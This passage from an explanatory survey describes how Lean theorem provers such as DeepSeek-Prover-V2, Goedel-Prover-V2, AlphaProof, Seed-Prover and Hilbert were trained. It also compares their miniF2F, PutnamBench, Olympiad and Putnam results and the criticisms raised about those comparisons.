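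Ren and colleagues instead prompted DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, to reason about a theorem and then sketch its proof in Lean, as in Draft, Sketch, and Prove. A 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to prove each claim in the sketch, with the earlier claims available as assumptions. In the problem about (21n + 4)/(14n + 3), for example, the prover could use the two equations from Euclid's algorithm to prove that the greatest common divisor is 1.

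If the small prover filled every gap, the team joined the pieces into one complete proof and attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. They kept only theorems that the small prover had failed to prove in one piece, which gave them a few hundred examples of reasoning followed by a difficult proof. They fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter model on these examples and a larger number of proofs without reasoning, then applied GRPO. Early in that stage, they penalised proofs that left out the claims planned in the reasoning, because the model's proofs often didn't follow its plan. The team also used the intermediate claims as easier practice problems.

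The finished model can write a proof with or without reasoning, depending on the prompt, which allows a comparison on miniF2F:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per attempt | 762 | 6,752 |
| 1 attempt | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| 32 attempts | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 attempts | 76.7% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 attempts | 78.3% | 88.9% |

An attempt with reasoning is about nine times as long as one without, but the extra length is worthwhile when the model can make many attempts. With reasoning, 32 attempts use about 216,000 tokens and score nearly six points higher than 1,024 attempts without it, which use about 780,000. Some of the gap may be due to training, because the reinforcement learning concentrated on the reasoning mode.

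With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model proved all 70 algebra problems from the MATH dataset in the test half but only 10 of the 20 IMO problems. It also proved 49 of 658 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 attempts each. Ren and colleagues then gave it 15 recent AIME problems along with their answers, and it proved 6. DeepSeek-V3, working in ordinary language, found the right answer to 8 of the 15. The tasks differ, since finding an answer doesn't require a proof, but the results suggest that formal proving had come fairly close to informal problem-solving at this level.

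### Goedel-Prover-V2

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) obtained higher scores with much smaller models in *Goedel-Prover-V2*. They started from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, a family of open general-purpose models. They mainly added practice problems of suitable difficulty, correction of failed proofs, and model averaging.

The team checked by hand a sample of the unsolved statements in the first Goedel-Prover's data and found that over 80% were mistranslations. They therefore trained a better translator, whose translations passed their test for 228 of 300 contest problems, compared with 161 for Kimina's translator. They then produced "scaffolded data", new practice problems near the limit of what the prover could solve.

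Some of these problems come from proofs that Lean rejected. Such a proof may still contain a sensible intermediate goal, which the Lean tactic `extract_goal` turns into a separate theorem. The goal may be false, so the team also added its negation.

Other problems come from a general-purpose model, which writes easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. One suggested change takes an inequality about positive numbers with a + b + c = 1 and replaces the condition with xy + yz + zx = xyz, which is equivalent to 1/x + 1/y + 1/z = 1. The old inequality still holds for 1/x, 1/y and 1/z, but the connection is harder to spot. The team then translated these problems into Lean and used language models to discard the mistranslated and trivial ones.

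**Correction.** When Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the error messages and its earlier reasoning, and writes a new version. In the main tests it could do this twice. During reinforcement learning, the tasks were split evenly between writing new proofs and correcting failed ones. The team kept only tasks on which the model succeeded at least once but no more than 75% of the time. They also dropped the penalty for drifting from the earlier model and stopped dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. In the example with two correct proofs out of eight, the advantage would then be 0.75 for each correct proof and −0.25 for each failed one.

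**Averaging.** Late in training, the model solved more problems on its first attempt but fewer in 32 attempts, because its attempts had become too alike. The team therefore mixed the parameters of the trained model, θ, with those of the model it started from, θ_0:

new parameters = (1 − α) θ_0 + α θ.

If α is 0.8 and training has moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.60, the mixed value is 0.58. The team mixed parameters this way after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

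The table compares the main open whole-proof models on the test half of miniF2F. The 2025 reasoning models were tested on a version that corrects some faulty statements, which may explain a little of their lead over the two older provers.

| Prover | Parameters | 32 attempts | Largest number of attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 7 billion | 50.0% | 60.2% (102,400) |
| Goedel-Prover | 7 billion | 57.6% | 64.7% (25,600) |
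| Kimina-Prover Preview | 72 billion | 68.9% | 80.7% (8,192) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | 75.6% | 82.0% (8,192) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192) |
| Kimina-Prover, later version | 70 billion | 84.0% | 87.7% (1,024) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | 84.6% | 90.2% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 88.1% | 92.2% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with correction | 32 billion | 90.4% | 92.6% (1,024) |

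The later Kimina-Prover also reached 92.2% by continuing to train while it worked on the test problems, with an unknown amount of computation.

PutnamBench then had 644 problems. The 32-billion-parameter Goedel model solved 43 of them with 32 attempts, 57 with 32 attempts and correction, and 86 with 184 attempts and correction.

The 8-billion-parameter model beat a 671-billion-parameter one that had supplied some of its training data. Lin and colleagues built their first training set by sampling proofs from both sizes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and the larger one also supplied examples of correction. The small model is still useful to anyone who wants to run a prover with less compute, but its lead does not show that a team could have trained such a good small model without the large one.

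### Which changes made the difference

The experiments on Goedel-Prover-V2 separate some of the possible causes, most clearly correction. At 32 attempts, correction added 2.3 points on miniF2F and 14 solved problems on PutnamBench, but it also used extra computation. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, treat 32 attempts with correction as requiring roughly as much computation as 64 without. The 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 89.8% on miniF2F with 64 uncorrected attempts, so for the same computation, correction added only about half a point.

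Longer correction looks much better. When Lin and colleagues allowed five rounds and 128,000 tokens, the model reached 92.7% with 32 attempts, slightly more than it had with 8,192 uncorrected ones. The corrected attempts used at most about 4 million tokens per problem. To use that few, the uncorrected ones would have had to average 500 tokens each, far less than a typical proof with reasoning. Removing the error messages lowered the scores considerably, so the benefit did not come only from trying again. Removing the model's earlier reasoning lowered them slightly.

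Longer reinforcement learning steadily raised the one-attempt score. It raised the 32-attempt score much only when the model could correct its proofs, perhaps because the earlier fine-tuning had included few good examples of correction. Averaging the trained model with the starting model improved the 32-attempt score at intermediate mixtures, but a larger share of the starting model lowered the one-attempt score. The team found no significant differences among several variants of GRPO.

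The scaffolded data, the newer base model and DeepSeek's proofs could each account for more of the improvement than correction or averaging, but none of these experiments removes or replaces any of them. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.6% at 32 attempts without any correction, 27 points above the first Goedel-Prover, so most of the gain must have come from the base model, the data and the use of long reasoning.

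### Smaller models and smaller gains in 2026

Leang and colleagues continued this approach with models of 4 and 32 billion parameters. They used Goedel's translator and its 32-billion-parameter prover to help produce about 800,000 checked training examples. They trained on easy problems first, then medium, then hard. When translation or proof failed, they sorted the errors into seven categories, such as mismatched number types or invented theorem names. A language model then wrote simpler problems aimed at the step that had failed, which raised translation's success rate by a relative 30%.

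They limited each training example to 8,000 tokens to save computation. If the reasoning and the proof together exceeded that limit, they kept only the proof.

They also broke the usual rule of training only on proofs that Lean has accepted. A language model rewrote each statement in five ways, for example as a more general theorem or as a lemma towards it, and Pythagoras-Prover wrote one proof for each version. The team checked that each proof referred to the right statement but did not run Lean on it, because checking had come to take the most computation. When they did run Lean on 2,000 of these examples, 87.8% passed. Examples made this way formed most of a final training set of about 2 million.

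With 32 attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 86.1% on miniF2F, 1.5 points more than the Goedel model twice its size. The 32-billion-parameter model's best score was 93.0%, one problem more than Goedel-Prover-V2's 92.6%. On PutnamBench it solved 93 of 672 problems, or 13.8%, while Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 13.4% of a slightly smaller set. The improvement was therefore mainly in the small model. Scores on miniF2F can't rise much further, but scores on PutnamBench can, and this training method had hardly raised them in a year.

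Reinforcement learning again helped only modestly. Leang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of their earlier training data, which left little for the model to learn afterwards. This is plausible, but the gains were also small in DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, whose data was much less carefully selected by difficulty.

The same team built a 4-billion-parameter diffusion model, which refines a draft of the whole proof over several passes instead of writing it from start to finish. It produced proofs 2.58 times as fast as the team's ordinary model of the same size but solved fewer problems.

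Each of the later Goedel and Pythagoras models learned partly from proofs by an earlier open prover, and all of them began as large models with extensive general training. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) built a prover without that starting point. It works step by step, like HyperTree Proof Search, and scored 50.8% on miniF2F with 16 attempts while using about a ninetieth of the older system's computation. They released everything needed to repeat the work, and they criticise stronger open provers for being released without their data or training process. That criticism is too broad, because both Goedel teams released code and data, but many groups publish only the finished model.

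*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model that can call the Lean compiler as a tool to test code at any point in its reasoning. Its developers trained it to do this with reinforcement learning. Goedel-Prover-V2, by contrast, receives error messages only after it has finished a proof. Lin and colleagues considered letting Goedel-Prover-V2 call Lean as a tool, but decided against it because they thought models of its size would struggle to follow the rules for tool calls while also writing long Lean proofs.

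## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning on formalised problems

About a year before Goedel-Prover-V2, Google DeepMind had trained a Lean prover, AlphaProof, by reinforcement learning on far more problems than the open projects used. Like HyperTree Proof Search, AlphaProof chooses one tactic at a time and searches over proof states. DeepMind announced it in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), and Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

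### Eighty million practice problems

AlphaProof uses two neural networks. The formaliser, a fine-tuned version of DeepMind's general-purpose model Gemini, translates problems from ordinary language into Lean, and the solver looks for proofs. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the solver began as a pre-trained language model, which DeepMind fine-tuned on mathematics, Lean and other code before reinforcement learning.

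According to DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the *Nature* paper *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the formaliser turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, an average of about 80 versions per problem, and its pass@1 was 60%. In 2022, Codex translated about 25% of a different set of problems perfectly. If the 80 million statements had the same error rate as the formaliser's first attempts, about 32 million would be wrong.

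Incorrectly formalised statements can still be useful because AlphaProof, like DeepSeek-Prover, tries to disprove each statement as well as prove it. Suppose a problem asks to prove that n² > n for every whole number n above 1, and the formaliser leaves out "above 1". The Lean version is false because 1² is not greater than 1. AlphaProof can prove the negation with the counterexample n = 1, and the solver then trains on that proof.

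This doesn't rescue every bad translation, because a mistake can also make a statement trivial, and a trivial statement teaches the solver almost nothing.

### Estimating how much proof remains

For each proof state, the solver proposes tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. These estimates guide the tree search, much as the critic's estimates did in HyperTree Proof Search. Each tactic has a reward of −1, according to *Alphaproof and the IMO*, course slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai. A state that needs five more tactics is therefore worth −5, and the search prioritises states with values closer to zero.

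When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, HyperTree Proof Search multiplies their estimated chances of success. AlphaProof instead uses the value of the hardest subgoal, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on an explanation by AlphaProof developer Julian Schrittwieser.

Suppose one tactic splits the goal into two subgoals that each need six more tactics, and another leaves a single goal that needs eight. Counting the first tactic, the split is worth −7 and the alternative −9, so the search ranks the split higher, but the complete proof would take 13 tactics with the split and nine without it. The rule thus favours dividing a problem into manageable parts, even when this makes the proof longer. It also avoids Lample and colleagues' assumption that subgoals succeed or fail independently.

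DeepMind trained the solver on every proof or disproof that the search found. The training covered millions of problems and ran for weeks before the 2024 Olympiad.

It is unclear how much the tree search contributes. Stanislas Polu, who developed GPT-f, said he had tried hard to get more out of such a search and had never convinced himself that it beat plain expert iteration. Jason Rute, another researcher in the field, replied that AlphaZero's method is a way to train as well as to search, and that in Lample and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way had learned much faster than with expert iteration. Both comments appear in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a thread that Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team started on the Lean community's forum. Neither man had seen the details of AlphaProof, which DeepMind published over a year later.

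### Test-time reinforcement learning

If the ordinary search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can continue training on that problem alone:

1. A language model writes many variants of the target problem.
2. The solver tries to prove or disprove each variant, and trains on the proofs it finds.
3. The improved solver returns to the target, and the process continues until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

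Until the solver proves the target theorem, it has no complete proof of it to learn from. It can already prove some easier variants, though, and may learn steps from them that it needs for the target. Polu and colleagues' graded practice problems worked in a similar way, but AlphaProof's variants are all close to a single theorem.

The first problem of the 2024 Olympiad shows what a useful variant might look like. It asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n,

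⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. A variant might ask only about whole numbers α. That version is easy, because for n = 2 the sum is 3α, which is a multiple of 2 only if α is even. Another variant might restrict α to numbers between 0 and 1. A solver that has proved both has much of what it needs for the full problem, since any real number is a whole number plus a fraction.

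According to DAIR.AI Academy's summary, AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands of variants, and training on them adds 15 percentage points to what extensive search achieves alone. That is a large gain for a method applied after more search has stopped helping. At BFS-Prover's rate of about 1.2 points per doubling of attempts, 15 points would take more than 12 doublings, although the rate surely varies with the prover and the problems.

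The method also needs a lot of compute. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, put the main training at tens of thousands of TPU-days (one of Google's chips running for a day) and test-time training at several TPU-days per problem. The second figure seems too low for the Olympiad, where AlphaProof needed up to three days. In that time, a single TPU would have only about a second for each of 250,000 variants, so DeepMind probably used many chips at once.

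### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024, DeepMind tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, on that year's Olympiad problems. In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and a fast symbolic engine derives their consequences.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 7 |
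| 3 | Combinatorics | unsolved | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | unsolved | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |

The total of 28 points out of 42 was the highest silver-medal score, one point below gold. Of the 609 human contestants, 58 won gold, and only five solved problem 6. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the problem selection committee, marked the solutions by the Olympiad's rules.

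This was the first time an AI system had reached medal standard at the Olympiad. The problems were new, so their solutions could not have been in AlphaProof's training data. In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 still proved only 10 of the 20 older Olympiad problems in miniF2F's test set, with 8,192 attempts at each.

People translated all six problems by hand into Lean or AlphaGeometry's own language, but they did not supply answers to the four problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof. According to a passage from the *Nature* paper quoted in Wieser's later thread, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidates with the help of Python programs, and the right answer was among them in all four cases. Gowers said that AlphaProof then eliminated many of the wrong ones with easy counterexamples. In problem 1, for example, the candidate "all integers" fails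 at α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 is not a multiple of 2. For problem 5, AlphaProof had the right answer but could not prove it.

This is a harder test than miniF2F, which usually gives the answer in the statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, wrote in Wieser's 2024 thread that he would have criticised the claim harshly if people had provided the answers.

### Time, translation and the missed problems

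Buzzard objected to the word "medal". Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas AlphaProof took up to three days, and he expected that the students would also have solved far more in three days. Wieser joked in reply that a medallist probably also has to be human and under 20, but he didn't dispute the point about time. Buzzard's objection is a fair criticism of the comparison with students, since three days is eight times the length of the whole contest. It doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, and Buzzard himself said that the result was far ahead of earlier work.

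The manual translation is harder to assess. A Lean statement contains no hint of the proof, but someone has to choose how to express each idea, and those choices can make a problem easier or harder to work with. Myers warned that problem 5 is especially easy to state wrongly. Because its formaliser got 60% right at the first attempt, DeepMind could not safely have relied on it to translate the six contest problems. Simon Willison, a software developer, considered DeepMind's 2025 gold medal much more impressive, because a single model earned it within the time limit and without manual translation. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced that result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

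A more serious criticism, made in *alphaproof and the imo*, an essay on the blog lemmata, is that the harder problems AlphaProof failed on needed deeper understanding and more creativity. The essay suggests that such systems may only be able to grind out straightforward solutions.

The difficulty of writing proofs in Lean may also explain the failures. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, which people also find hard to formalise. Myers later wrote Lean solutions to both by hand. His solution to problem 5 was longer than any Olympiad solution then in the two main Lean collections, and his solution to problem 3 was longer still. A prover that builds a proof one tactic at a time could therefore have failed because the formal proofs were long, even if it was capable of finding the ideas. Two failures are too few to decide between these explanations, but AlphaProof's solution to problem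 6, which only five contestants solved, is evidence against the claim that it could only solve straightforward problems.

AlphaProof's proofs don't look human. Floris van Doorn, a Lean user, noticed that the proof for problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, then solves the entire problem in the base case, so the induction serves no purpose. The reward of −1 for each tactic should discourage such detours, but a harmless but pointless step can remain once the search has found a proof. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, thought the strange style showed that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from human proofs.

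### Beyond school mathematics

Buzzard also pointed out that Olympiad problems need only a small set of techniques, and no calculus or group theory. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof outperformed earlier systems on past contest problems, including undergraduate ones. One of AlphaProof's published proofs, for problem B5 of the 2018 Putnam, needs calculus.

The problem concerns a function f that sends each point (x, y) of the plane to a point (f₁, f₂). Its partial derivatives are continuous and positive everywhere, and they satisfy

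(∂f₁/∂x)(∂f₂/∂y) > ¼ (∂f₁/∂y + ∂f₂/∂x)².

The task is to prove that f never sends two different points to the same place. AlphaProof supposes that it does, so that f(a) = f(b) for different points a and b. Let v = (v₁, v₂) be the difference a − b. The proof follows f along the line from b to a by means of the function g(t) = f(b + tv) · v, where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Its derivative is

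g′(t) = (∂f₁/∂x)v₁² + (∂f₁/∂y + ∂f₂/∂x)v₁v₂ + (∂f₂/∂y)v₂².

The condition on the derivatives makes this expression positive, so g(1) is greater than g(0). But if f(a) = f(b), the two would be equal, which is a contradiction. AlphaProof proves the final inequality with `nlinarith`, the tactic from the easy miniF2F example, and supplies the square that the tactic needs. The inventive step is projecting f onto the line between the two points.

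DeepMind published its Putnam proofs only as PDF pages, to reduce the chance that they would leak into other models' training data. When Timothy Chow copied out one of them and ran it, he got an error, apparently because a later version of mathlib had changed one of the tactics.

According to Nature Asia's English summary, the developers acknowledge that AlphaProof has limits on other kinds of difficult problem. Chen and Jiang point out that contest problems use concepts mathlib already contains, whereas research often requires new definitions. They add that mathlib's support for Olympiad geometry was so thin that DeepMind needed a second system even for the contest, and that few universities could afford the computation.

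### AlphaProof as a tool for Gemini

DeepMind has since made AlphaProof part of a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes how it works. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a Lean proof with gaps, much like the sketches in Draft, Sketch, and Prove, and can send the gaps to AlphaProof. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message for each one. A disproof is useful because it reveals that the plan depends on a false claim.

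Their example is a problem that Paul Erdős and his collaborators left open. It concerns two sets of numbers, those written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and those written that way in base 4. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N becomes. In the run shown, AlphaProof proved three of Gemini's four lemmas in ten minutes but failed on the central one. Gemini classed that lemma as too large and split it into smaller ones about places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that remained in under three minutes, which established that the answer is no.

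The full system, which also keeps and ranks earlier attempts, solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues then reran simpler versions on those nine:

| System | Erdős problems solved, out of the nine |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof alone, tree search only | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Lean, no AlphaProof | 9 |

The comparison put AlphaProof at some disadvantage because it ran without test-time reinforcement learning. But the choice of problems favoured it, since a system containing AlphaProof had already solved all nine, and Gemini still solved them without it. The team compared costs on six of the problems. Giving Gemini access to AlphaProof made the search more efficient on two and made no clear difference on the other four. AlphaProof itself used about 27.5 TPU-hours per problem, or about $60.

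Tsoukalas and colleagues were surprised by how well Gemini did without AlphaProof. When they planned the project, simple loops between a language model and Lean had performed poorly on contest problems, so they built a more elaborate system. They attribute the change to better language models and to Lean's error messages, and they expect the full system's remaining advantage on the hardest problems to shrink as the models improve.

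## Lemma-by-lemma provers and general-purpose models as agents

In mid-2025, language models were still far better at mathematics in ordinary language than in Lean. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) cites a human-checked study in which reasoning models solved about 83% of PutnamBench informally, while the best open prover had proved only 13% in Lean. Several groups closed most of this gap by having one model plan a proof in ordinary language and then proving the plan's lemmas in Lean one at a time.

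Draft, Sketch, and Prove had used the same division of work in Isabelle, but an attempt failed if a single gap stayed open. The newer systems keep what they have proved and work on the rest:

1. A language model writes an informal proof.
2. A model states the main steps as Lean lemmas, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and writes a main proof that uses them. Lean checks that the main proof would be complete if the lemmas were proved.
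3. A prover tries to prove each lemma, and in some systems also tries to disprove it.
4. If a lemma is false, the system revises the plan. If a lemma is too hard, the system treats it as a new theorem and returns to step 1.
5. The lemmas already proved stay available for later attempts.

### One problem in five lemmas

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), by a team at ByteDance, includes a sketch for problem A2 of the 1999 Putnam. The task is to prove that a polynomial p that is never negative for real x is a sum of squares of polynomials. The right-hand column shows the sketch's five lemmas applied to p = (x − 1)²(x² + 1).

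| Lemma | In the example |
|---|---|
| 1. If p is zero, the claim holds. | does not apply |
| 2. If p is not zero, then p = h²q, where q is positive everywhere. | h = x − 1, q = x² + 1 |
| 3. A polynomial q that is positive everywhere is a sum of two squares. | q = x² + 1² |
| 4. Then p is also a sum of two squares. | p = (x(x − 1))² + (x − 1)² |
| 5. A sum of two squares has the form the problem asks for. | two polynomials in the list |

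The main proof uses lemma 1 if p is zero and lemmas 2 to 5 otherwise. Lean accepts this structure before anyone has proved the lemmas, so the prover can work on all five in parallel.

Lemmas 1, 4 and 5 are fairly routine, and most of the mathematics is in the other two. If the prover failed on lemma 3, the system would write a new informal proof for it and split it further. One way to prove the lemma is to factorise q into quadratics with no real roots, complete the square in each, and combine the results with the identity (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

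Suppose the sketch had assumed in lemma 3 only that q is not zero. The constant polynomial q = −1 would disprove the lemma, and the system would correct the sketch. Other false lemmas are harder to spot because they result from Lean's conventions. Lean gives a divergent infinite sum the value 0, so a lemma stating that an infinite sum of positive terms is positive is false unless it also assumes that the sum converges. ByteDance's team gave a list of such conventions to the model that judged sketches during training.

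Seed-Prover 1.5 makes three attempts at each lemma, with up to three rounds per attempt, and splits lemmas to a depth of four. If the theorem is still unproved, the prover starts again with the lemmas it has proved.

Lemmas can also come from a failed proof instead of a plan. The system in *MechMath* (2026) replaces each faulty part of a proof with `sorry`, proves that part as a separate theorem, and puts the result back.

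### Four versions of the method

ByteDance's first system, the subject of *Seed-Prover* (2025), is a single model trained to write useful lemmas before the main theorem. It stores every lemma it proves in a pool shared by all its attempts at a problem. The team set three levels of effort:

- The light setting makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages and the model's own summaries. It takes one or two hours. One problem from the 2022 Olympiad needed 8,192 attempts without revision, but the light setting was enough to prove it.
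- The medium setting also works separately on difficult lemmas that the main attempts have stated but failed to prove.
- The heavy setting starts with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, for example that an unknown function is injective or periodic. It tries to prove or disprove each one, which takes days, then passes a few hundred of the most useful results to the medium setting.

The heavy setting can therefore make progress without a plan for the whole proof. The team found that lemmas the model had rarely managed to prove were often crucial to the final proof.

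Seed-Prover 1.5 divides the work among three models. One writes informal proofs, another turns them into sketches, and a third proves the lemmas. The third can test a lemma in Lean, search mathlib or run Python, with up to 28 tool calls per attempt. During reinforcement learning, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10. The sketch model earned a reward only when Lean accepted its sketch, the sketch had at least three lemmas, and a language-model judge rated it highly. The judge would reject a sketch for a single false lemma.

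*Aristotle* (2025) describes the prover built by Harmonic, a start-up. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle proves lemmas by searching over tactics. Its model has more than 200 billion parameters. After a failed attempt, it marks each lemma as proved or unproved and prompts a language model to improve the list of lemmas. While working on a problem, it also retrains on its own proof searches, including those for lemmas from other sketches.

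A plan with mistakes can still be useful. In its informal proof for problem 4 of the 2025 Olympiad, Aristotle argued that a sequence of positive integers becomes strictly decreasing and so must eventually be constant, which is a contradiction. It kept the main idea and repaired the logic while writing the Lean proof.

Varambally and colleagues built Hilbert entirely from existing models. Gemini 2.5 Pro does the planning, and Goedel-Prover-V2 makes the first four attempts at each lemma because it is cheaper to run. If these fail, Gemini checks whether the lemma is true and tries to write a short proof, using facts retrieved from mathlib. If a failed proof is longer than 30 lines, Hilbert stops revising it. Hilbert splits unproved lemmas again, to a depth of at most five.

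| System | Source of the plan | What the system keeps | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover, medium | the prover itself | a pool of lemmas from all attempts | 331 of 657 (50.4%) |
| Hilbert | Gemini 2.5 Pro | proofs of the lemmas in a sketch | 462 of 660 (70.0%) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | a ByteDance model for informal proofs | proved lemmas, also after a restart | 580 of 660 (87.9%) |
| Aristotle | a language model prompted in stages | proved lemmas and what it learns from its searches | – |

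*Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that the first Seed-Prover used 18 days on an Nvidia H20 chip per problem and version 1.5 used 10. It lists AlphaProof at 56.1% with about 500 TPU-days per problem. The chips differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but Seed-Prover 1.5 clearly needed less computation than AlphaProof and scored much higher.

Seed-Prover proved all but one problem in the test half of miniF2F, and Hilbert proved all but two. Both failed on the same inequality from the 2007 Olympiad shortlist.

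### How much decomposition adds

The clearest evidence comes from two ways of using Gemini 2.5 Pro on miniF2F, both included in a comparison by Varambally and colleagues. The model scored 49.1% with 16,384 attempts at writing complete Lean proofs. Delta Prover, a ByteDance system that uses the same model to split problems and repair proofs, scored 95.9% with the same number of calls. Since Delta Prover uses no specialised prover, the whole gain comes from how it organises Gemini's work. The comparison does not separate the effect of splitting from that of repair.

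Varambally and colleagues also varied how many levels of splitting Hilbert could use on a problem. It scored 75% on miniF2F with no splitting, 98.4% with two levels and 98.7% with three. The 75% baseline exaggerates the gain because it comes from only four attempts by Goedel-Prover-V2, which reaches 92.2% with 8,192 attempts. The full Hilbert system scores 99.2%, solving 17 more problems than Goedel-Prover-V2 does with 8,192 attempts.

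The benefit depends heavily on the planner. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini with gpt-oss-120b, a weaker open model from OpenAI, Hilbert's PutnamBench total fell from 462 problems to 88. Goedel-Prover-V2 alone had already solved 86 problems from a slightly smaller set by correcting its own proofs, so splitting a theorem into lemmas apparently helps little if the planner can't split it well.

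The prover in Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 359 PutnamBench problems by itself, compared with 580 for the full system. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or above, the prover alone solved 10 and the full system solved 33. However, the full system used more computation, and its team did not report a run of the prover alone with the same amount.

### The 2025 Olympiad

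Seed-Prover and Aristotle each proved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, but under different conditions. ByteDance entered Seed-Prover at the organisers' invitation, with all proofs due by 18 July. Seed-Prover had proved problems 2, 3, 4 and 5 by then and finished problem 1 afterwards. Human contestants needed full marks on five problems for gold, so Seed-Prover was one problem short at the deadline. *Aristotle* reports five proofs and calls the result equivalent to gold, but doesn't say when each proof was finished.

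In both cases, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and language models proposed answers where a problem asked for one. Each team also used a separate program for the geometry problem, and ByteDance's solved it in two seconds. Neither system solved problem 6. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores the same year with proofs in ordinary language, which human judges marked.

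A typical human solution to problem 1, about lines through a triangle of grid points, uses the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle. This is obvious from a picture but cumbersome to state and prove in Lean, and Aristotle found an algebraic proof based on permutations instead. When ByteDance later ran Seed-Prover 1.5 on the same contest, it took 16.5 hours on problem 1 and five hours on problem 3.

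### The 2025 Putnam

In December 2025, AxiomProver became the first of these systems to have a reported score from the day of a Putnam competition. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, it solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the contest and the other four over the following days. The company describes AxiomProver as an ensemble of agents, meaning language models that repeatedly call tools and act on the results.

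Other teams tried the same problems later. Li, Zhu and Ren (2026), in *MerLean-Prover*, collect the times and add those of their own system:

| System | Solved | Minutes on problem A5 | Total minutes for all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | 10 | unsolved | – |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | unsolved | – |
| AxiomProver | 12 | 518 | 2,682 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | 2,040 | 3,889 |
| MerLean-Prover | 12 | 235 | 789 |

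AxiomProver's total here is the sum of the times Axiom Math published. Li and colleagues give a total of 2,577 minutes because they list lower times for two problems.

These times are hard to compare with a student's six hours, because the systems ran on different hardware and a system can work on several problems at once. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved its 11 problems within nine hours, but its budget allowed up to 40 H20-days per problem, enough to run more than 100 chips on one problem for all nine hours. AxiomProver solved problem B4 after the contest, but its published time for B4 is only 112 minutes. That time probably leaves out earlier failed attempts, unless the prover started on B4 late.

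The proofs are also much longer than a contestant's. AxiomProver's proof of A5 runs to 2,054 lines and contains 52 theorems.

### How Numina-Lean-Agent ran

Numina-Lean-Agent uses no model trained specially for proving theorems. Junqi Liu announced in the Lean forum thread *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (2026) that the agent had solved all 12 Putnam 2025 problems using versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2.

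Joseph Myers, who had commented on AlphaProof's Olympiad result, asked who had chosen the settings. The team's paper reported different budgets for different problems and described a special mechanism for A5, in which separate agents handled parts of the proof. Myers distinguished systems frozen before the contest from those that people configured once after seeing the problems and those that people adjusted repeatedly in response to failures. He would count a proof from the first kind as a genuine AI solution, and one from the last as closer to a collaboration between people and AI.

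Liu replied that the team had worked out the budgets after the proofs were finished, and that the agent had decided on its own to split up A5. If so, nobody steered the system through that problem. He didn't say in that reply whether the team had fixed the system before the contest or how many runs it made, so Myers's question is still partly unanswered.

### Aleph and the cost of PutnamBench

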